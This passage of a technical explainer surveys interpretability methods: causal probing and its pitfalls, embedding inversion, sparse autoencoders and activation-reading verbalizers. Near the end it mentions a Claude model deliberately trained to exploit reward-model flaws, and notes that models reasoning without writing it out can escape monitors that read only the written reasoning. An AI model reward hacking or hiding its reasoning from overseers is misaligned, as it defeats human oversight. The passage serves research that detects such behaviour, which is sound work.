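They also applied LEACE to every layer in turn, so that later layers couldn't rebuild the part of speech in a linear form. For LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. This is strong evidence that the model uses part-of-speech information. But for Pythia 6.9B, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits, which is worse than the 2.66 bits of a predictor that uses only how common each token is. A model that merely lacked the part of speech shouldn't do worse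 than that predictor, so some of the increase probably came from later layers mishandling the edited vectors.

In 2025, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared the methods on three of the original six properties:

| Property | Method | Directions removed | Words correct after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
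|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical link | INLP | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Grammatical link | LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | INLP | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | INLP | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than INLP did. Removing a property with LEACE, or with a method based on differences between averages, always did more damage than removing random directions. This supports the original finding that BERT uses these properties, but the size of the effect changes greatly. Removing the 12 tags lowered performance by about 32 points in the original experiment and by only 4 with LEACE.

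The random control is easier to pass when a method removes few directions. Twelve random directions out of 768 contain little of the variation between vectors, probably much less than the twelve that separate parts of speech. Removing random directions that contain the same amount of variation would be a stricter control. The other control is somewhat reassuring, because accuracy rose to between 96.6% and 96.8% for all three properties when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues returned the correct values after LEACE.

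### Swapping part of a vector

Researchers can also change a property's value instead of removing it. In activation patching, they run the network on a source text, store a vector, and then use it to replace the corresponding vector while the network processes a base text. The source could be "The beer was cold" and the base "The ramen was cold".

Swapping the whole vector changes everything that differs between the texts. To swap only the information along one direction v of length 1, as Tigges and colleagues did with sentiment, they compute

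h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

This requires a suitable direction. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn one. The researcher proposes a step in the network's computation, such as identifying the dish. DAS then searches for a rotation of the vectors in which swapping certain coordinates changes the output as expected if the network performs that step. Its score is the share of swaps that produce the expected output. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version that also learns how many coordinates to swap.

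A small network from Geiger and colleagues shows why rotation matters. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" only if both are 1. Its hidden vector is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "yes" if the sum of the two entries is greater than 1.8:

| Inputs | Hidden vector | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | no |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | yes |

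Replacing the first input in the first text's vector with that of the second text should change the answer to "yes". But replacing only the vector's first entry gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, and the answer is still "no", because each input is represented by a combination of the two entries. Rotating the vectors back by 20 degrees puts each input in its own coordinate, and replacing the first coordinate then changes the answer to "yes".

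The interpretation of a swap can be wrong even when the success rate is perfect. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to decide whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. DAS found a set of directions that seemed to represent the relation between the two words, such as the fact that every dog is a mammal, and 100% of the swaps worked. Closer inspection showed that those directions contained separate representations of the two words, so the swaps had copied both words rather than the relation between them. Similarly, a swap from beer to ramen could copy the word itself rather than a category such as "food people expect to be hot".

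### Removing the dish can damage the sentiment

Kumar, Tan and Sharma showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may also rely on features correlated with the property it is trained to predict. Projecting out the probe's direction can therefore damage those features.

Suppose the first entry of h is the sentiment and the second is the dish. More of the ramen reviews in the probe's training data are positive, so the probe learns the weights (1, 2) instead of (0, 1). The projection changes two equally positive reviews as follows:

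| Review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, ramen | (0.5, 2) | (−0.4, 0.2) |
| Positive, pizza | (0.5, −2) | (1.2, −0.6) |

Before the projection, a head that used only the first entry gave both reviews the same score. Afterwards, it called the ramen review negative and the pizza review even more positive than before. Someone looking only at the change in accuracy would conclude that the classifier had used the dish.

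Kumar and colleagues tested this with classifiers whose training did not reward using the property, because it had the same value in every training text. One classifier predicted the sentiment of tweets, and the property was the author's race. When sentiment and race were correlated in the data used to train INLP, removing race eventually lowered the classifier's accuracy to below 60%. Amnesic probing would have wrongly indicated that the classifier used race.

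The simplest remedy is to balance the probe's data so that both dishes have the same number of positive reviews. That may not be possible for every correlated feature. LEACE has a related problem, even though it doesn't use a probe's weights. If ramen reviews are more positive on average, the difference δ includes some sentiment. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, which makes the averages equal while preserving the covariance between the vector and the task label.

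### Traces that linear erasure leaves behind

A representation can still contain a property after the averages are made equal. In the earlier example, where the two entries had the same sign for ramen and opposite signs for pizza, the average vector for each dish is already (0, 0). LEACE would therefore change nothing, and a nonlinear probe could still identify every dish.

Among the positive reviews alone, even a linear probe would succeed, because the second entry is 1 for ramen and −1 for pizza. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* criticises methods that equalise only the overall averages, and proposes applying the condition within each task label. Ravfogel and colleagues had already suggested training each INLP probe on texts with a single label.

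*Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradients of nonlinear probes to choose its projections, and can remove traces that INLP misses. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a property from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

How much the remaining traces matter depends on what comes after the edited vector. If the vector goes straight into a linear head, LEACE guarantees that the average score is the same for ramen and pizza, whatever the head's weights are. If the edit is made in an earlier layer, the rest of the network may recover the dish from a nonlinear trace, so an unchanged output is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the dish.

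### Vectors that no text produces

An edited vector may also be unlike any vector the network normally produces. Suppose a class's vectors fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such shifts with three common methods: adding the difference between class averages, rebuilding vectors with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers. Otherwise, it can activate parts of the network that are inactive on real texts.

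In their example, a unit in the next layer computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero for every natural vector of either class, A or B. Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B vector (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, and this alone changes the prediction to A. The change depends on a unit that no natural vector activates, yet the experiment appears to confirm that the edited direction determines the class.

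A learned swap can fail in a similar way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov and colleagues, 2023) pointed this out. Suppose the first entry of h is 1 for ramen and −1 for pizza, but the head ignores it. The second entry affects the prediction but is 0 for every real review. DAS could learn the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. Swapping along v from ramen, (1, 0), into pizza, (−1, 0), gives (0, 1). The prediction changes because the second entry changed, even though the network never uses the dish. Checking whether the second entry is ever 1 for real reviews would reveal the problem.

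More flexible searches make false positives more likely. Grant and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues' argument that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear mapping can match any proposed algorithm to a network. A swap along a single direction that succeeds on new texts is therefore more convincing than one that needs an elaborate mapping.

To keep edited vectors realistic, Grant and colleagues add a loss term that pulls each one towards the average of natural vectors with the intended values. On artificial data, this reduced the distance between the edited and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and over 99% of swaps still had the predicted result. The term also helped the learned directions work on classes outside the training data. It reduces the risk that an edit activates a hidden route, but smaller shifts can still activate one.

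### Measuring how well an edit works

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed checking the edit itself before drawing conclusions from the output. They train separate probes on other data and use them to calculate two scores between 0 and 1. Completeness, C, measures how fully the edit changed the intended property. Selectivity, S, measures how little it changed another property. Reliability combines them:

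R = 2CS / (C + S)

Their test used BERT and sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The verb has to agree with "boy", so the edits targeted the number of the subject and were supposed to leave the number of "keys" alone. These are the best results for each method in the last layer:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the vector to the opposite value, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
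| FGSM | Follows a nonlinear probe's gradient to the opposite value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Same aim, stronger search | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Same aim, in repeated steps | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes the value | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the value from a small set of directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but reverses the value they find instead of removing it. With most settings, it made BERT, which had been 98.6% accurate before the edit, choose the wrong verb form in almost every sentence. This is strong evidence that BERT uses the information these probes find. The gradient methods were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, so a linear edit that works near the output may work less well in earlier layers.

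Canby and colleagues suspect that removal scores poorly because it has no counterpart in real text, where an English subject is either singular or plural. The probes that judge the edit have never seen a vector without grammatical number, so their output may be misleading and could account for part of the low scores. This problem may be smaller for dishes, because people do write reviews that name none, such as "The food was wonderful".

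They also argue that earlier criticism of these methods covered only linear removal. That is a fair defence of swaps and reversals, but not of INLP. Their other reply, that critics had studied whether models could relearn a property after its removal, doesn't apply to the experiments by Kumar and colleagues described above, which kept the classifier frozen.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same three scores to test a newer method, HDMI, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. HDMI was generally more reliable than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD, but FGSM was more selective on one set of agreement sentences. The best method therefore depends on the model, layer and property, so researchers need to check their edits each time.

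### Does the sentiment classifier use the dish?

It is safest to start by replacing "ramen" with "beer" in reviews such as "The ramen was cold" and comparing the predictions, as described earlier, because this test creates no unnatural vectors. If the predicted sentiment hardly changes in any review, the network's predictions barely depend on the dish for reviews of that kind, even if a probe identifies it perfectly.

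Replacing words can't show where the network uses the dish or whether it uses the direction the probe found. To test both, one could choose a layer and replace the ramen review's component along that direction with the beer review's. If this makes "cold" more positive, and the same swap between two ramen reviews changes little, the later layers probably use that direction. The edited vectors should also resemble those of real beer reviews.

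Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. A network that uses information about the dish might treat "cold" as praise for beer and "warm" as a complaint about it. An edit could then raise the scores of some reviews and lower others, with little effect on the average. Recording the change in each review's score is better.

These are the results one would expect at a given layer:

| Test | Later layers use the dish | Later layers ignore the dish |
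|---|---|---|
| Train a linear probe on balanced reviews | Better than guessing | Better than guessing |
| Swap the dish direction between reviews | Predictions move towards those for the other dish | Little change |
| Erase the dish with LEACE | More change than after removing random directions with the same variance | No more change than after random removal |
| Return the dish after erasing it and retrain the later layers | Original predictions largely return | Little to restore |

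If erasing the dish at one layer doesn't change the prediction, the network may still use the dish. It may have a second copy in another token's vector, or it may have used the dish at an earlier layer. For example, by the last layer, the encoder could have combined "ramen" with "cold" and stored the result as negative sentiment. A probe might still find the dish in h, but erasing it there would not change the prediction, even though replacing "ramen" with "beer" in the text would.

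## What can be read from a vector without choosing the property first?

A probe can detect only the property that the researcher trained it to predict. For example, a probe trained to predict the dish from a sentiment classifier's vectors won't reveal that the vectors also identify the reviewer's home town. More open-ended methods reconstruct the text from the vector, split the vector into features that a second network has learned, or use a language model to describe the vector in words.

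### Reconstructing the text

A language model's last-token vector determines the whole prompt, but most work on recovering text from vectors, called inversion, uses text embeddings. These vectors come from encoders trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, so that a search engine can compare them.

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, recovered 50% to 70% of a text's words from popular sentence embeddings. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tried to recover the exact text. If φ is the encoder and e is the embedding, they look for the text whose own embedding is most similar to e:

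x̂ = argmax over x of cos(φ(x), e)

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible texts of 32 tokens, so nobody can try them all. Their method, Vec2Text, starts with a guess and improves it:

1. A language model trained on millions of texts and their embeddings makes a first guess from e.
2. The encoder computes the embedding ê of that guess.
3. A second model receives the guess, e, ê and the difference e − ê, and writes a corrected guess.
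4. The second and third steps repeat up to 50 times. In the best version, the method keeps several candidate texts at each step, choosing those whose embeddings are closest to e.

The results for GTR, an encoder for document search, and for OpenAI's ada-002 show how much the corrections matter:

| Encoder and length of text | Method | Similarity to e | Texts recovered exactly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
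| GTR, 32 tokens | First guess | 0.91 | 0.0 |
| GTR, 32 tokens | 1 correction | 0.96 | 0.0 |
| GTR, 32 tokens | 50 corrections | 0.99 | 40.6 |
| GTR, 32 tokens | 50 corrections, several candidates | 0.99 | 92.0 |
| ada-002, about 32 tokens | 50 corrections, several candidates | 0.99 | 60.9 |
| ada-002, about 81 tokens | 50 corrections, several candidates | 0.99 | 8.0 |

The average similarity was 0.99 both when the method recovered 41% of the GTR texts and when it recovered 92%, so the exact wording depends on very small differences between embeddings. When Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to the embeddings, search quality fell by only 2%. The reconstructions' BLEU score, which measures their overlap with the original in short word sequences, fell to 13% of its earlier value.

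*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) also applies Vec2Text to commercial encoders, but with different data and settings, so its recovery rates can't be compared directly with the 92%. It tests no other inversion method, so an encoder that resists Vec2Text might still be vulnerable to another. Vec2Text needs a separate model for each encoder and many queries to that encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) recovers the key meaning of the text without training a model for each encoder. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) uses the final-layer vectors of all tokens instead of one pooled vector, so it can reconstruct the text position by position.

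The main weakness of inversion is that a language model can fill gaps with plausible words. When Morris and colleagues inverted embeddings of clinical notes, the name "Rhona Arntson" came back as "Rhona Arpson". A model trained on restaurant reviews might write "pizza" because pizza is common, even if the vector contains nothing about the dish. Comparing many reconstructions with the original reviews would show whether the model names the dish more accurately than guessing would.

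Morris and colleagues can check a guess without seeing the original text, by comparing the guess's embedding with the original's embedding, e. Two texts rarely have the same embedding, so if the match is exact, the guess is almost certainly right. This check would work less well for a sentiment classifier close to neural collapse, where "The ramen was wonderful" and "The pizza was wonderful" have almost the same vector.

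### Similarity and single labels

To measure how a training label affects inversion, one could train the same inversion model on an encoder's vectors before and after fine-tuning on sentiment. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, but the losses give a reason to expect a difference. Song and Raghunathan describe a common way to train sentence embeddings, in which the encoder Φ learns to recognise which sentence x_b occurred next to a sentence x_a:

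P(x_b | x_a) = exp(Φ(x_b) · Φ(x_a)) / Σₓ exp(Φ(x) · Φ(x_a))

The sum runs over the true neighbour and a sample of unrelated sentences. To pick the true neighbour from 1,024 equally likely candidates every time, the encoder needs at least 10 bits of information about x_a, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A two-way sentiment label carries at most one bit. If x_a is "The ramen was wonderful" and the candidates are "The broth was rich" and "The crust was crispy", the dish helps to choose between them, but the sentiment doesn't because both candidates are positive.

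Song and Raghunathan found that this kind of training also makes authors easier to identify. With 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, they classified hundreds of authors 1.5 to 3 times as well as with earlier style-analysis methods or with embeddings trained in other ways. But they studied word and sentence embeddings, not classifiers trained on one label.

*Text Revealer* (2022) attacks single-label classifiers, including one trained on emotions and one on Yelp reviews. It uses a classifier's predictions to generate text resembling the classifier's training data, with common phrases such as "feeling a little" as templates. It produces sentences such as "feel like glad to be here i feel welcomed". The attack doesn't start from the vector of a particular text, so it can't show how much of that text the vector retains.

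### Splitting the vector into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. In its standard form, it computes

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e) and ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Each entry of f is called a feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction. The dictionary usually has many more features than h has entries. Training on vectors from a large collection of texts lowers the average of

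L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. The columns of W_d have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the features and lengthening the columns. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest features.

After training, researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what those texts have in common, so they don't have to choose the properties in advance. If a feature in a sentiment classifier responded mainly to noodle soups, they could discover this even if they had never thought to train a probe for dishes.

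Minimizing the loss can also produce features that omit information a probe would find easily. In the earlier dish-probe example, the sentiment entry is 1 or −1 and the dish entry is 0.1 or −0.1. Suppose the dictionary has separate directions for positive, negative, ramen and pizza, with λ = 0.2. If a vector has size a along one of these directions, the loss is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. For the positive ramen review, the positive feature is therefore 0.9 and the ramen feature is 0. The features then distinguish the four reviews only by sentiment, although a linear probe on the vectors identifies every dish.

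A dictionary with one direction for each of the four reviews would have a slightly lower loss, 0.191 instead of 0.200. It would preserve information about the dish, but no single feature would stand for ramen. A researcher would find one feature for wonderful ramen and another for awful ramen, and would have to notice that both involve ramen.

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes work better on these features than on the original vectors. They used 113 datasets and concentrated on difficult conditions: few training examples, unequal class sizes, wrong labels, and test texts that differ from the training texts. Probes on the features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary probes didn't consistently improve on the ordinary probes alone. A researcher who already knows which property to look for therefore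 has little reason to train a sparse autoencoder first.

Even as a tool for discovery, a sparse autoencoder can miss ideas that were rare in its training texts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training. One of its habits was adding chocolate to recipes. A sparse autoencoder trained on general texts had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected this habit to the model's others, and it did not reliably help an AI agent find that idea.

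Researchers also disagree about whether such a dictionary is necessary. The usual argument for one is superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more features than neurons packs unrelated features into the same neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata presents this explanation as a working hypothesis. If it holds for text classifiers, researchers could learn a lot by examining the entries of h directly.

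### Asking a language model about the vector

A language model can also learn to take hidden vectors as input and answer questions about them, and is then called a verbalizer. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains a verbalizer on examples with known answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how the researcher makes each example: they give the model being studied a prompt designed to put a certain attribute into its vectors, store the vectors, and pair them with a question and an answer. In one example, a user has asked for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, the question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions such paradoxes.

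*Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this to a wider range of training data, to vectors from different layers, and to inputs with different numbers of vectors. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training combines the LatentQA conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and prediction of the words before or after the given vectors. A researcher could ask a trained oracle which dish a review is about and where the reviewer lives, without collecting labels for either question.

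An oracle's correct answer may be weaker evidence about the target model than it seems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the vector and then infer the answer from that text. For example, if asked whether the writer of "The ramen was cold" was disappointed, the oracle could recover the sentence and infer the disappointment itself, even if the target model had not yet combined "ramen" with "cold". Very flexible probes have the same problem, but an oracle can also draw on a whole language model's knowledge.

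Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles on the LatentQA data and found two further problems. Rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%, and the oracles gave confident false answers. On a question about bypassing electronic locks, for example, one produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Earlier results can also be hard to reproduce. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that LatentQA's released code and trained model did not work as a baseline.

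### Descriptions without a question

An oracle still needs someone to choose the question, and its training needs examples whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid both requirements with a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models, a verbalizer that turns a vector h into a description z, and a reconstructor that tries to recover h from z alone. Training lowers

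L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which it writes several descriptions of each vector and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that led to better reconstructions.

This loss does not require readable text, and some early runs produced garbled descriptions that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The reconstructions then explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in h, and further training raised this to 60% to 80%. To check for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them or translated them into French. Reconstruction quality fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

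A good reconstruction can omit a property that a probe would find. In the dish-probe example, if (1, 0.1) is described as "a positive restaurant review", the reconstructor might return (1, 0). If it did equally well on all four reviews, it would explain 99% of the variance even though no description mentioned a dish.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched information that the target model used. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the vector at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, changed related words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two outputs to the model's vector. The model switched to rhymes such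 as "mouse" and "house" about half the time.

In another case, the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions portrayed the user as a Russian speaker long before the answer began. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method also helped agents discover the hidden motivation of the deliberately misaligned version of Haiku 3.5. Agents with the descriptions succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, even without access to the model's training data, while agents with other interpretability tools succeeded in less than 3%. The choice of layer mattered, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the idea behind them.

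### How a verbalizer invents content

The descriptions contain many false statements. For the couplet, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, another named a source that the text did not mention. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training.

The loss may penalize such details only weakly. If the reconstructor produces similar vectors for "a text about Korean royal records" and for the title of one particular record, naming the wrong title barely increases the loss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested individual statements by deleting them from the description. Deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which statements were false. Statements about the general theme were more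 often true than specific details. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more often true.

Researchers can check a statement about the input against the text, but a statement about what the model inferred or intended needs other evidence, such as the edited rhyme or the faulty training data.

A simpler control for testing what a sentiment vector contains is to take many reviews, replace only "ramen" with "pizza", and compare the verbalizer's descriptions of the two sets of vectors. The verbalizer's only information about each review is the vector, so if it mentions Japanese food much more often for the ramen versions, the vectors must contain information about the dish, even if it invents many other details. If the descriptions don't differ, the vectors could still contain a small trace of the dish.

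Such a test might not require a new verbalizer for a fine-tuned language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between versions of the same model, though they did not study this carefully. Training a verbalizer from scratch takes a lot of compute, and for Gemma 3 27B the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token is impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

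Despite these drawbacks, the need for monitors that inspect hidden vectors directly is becoming more urgent, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey explains that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss misbehaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models.
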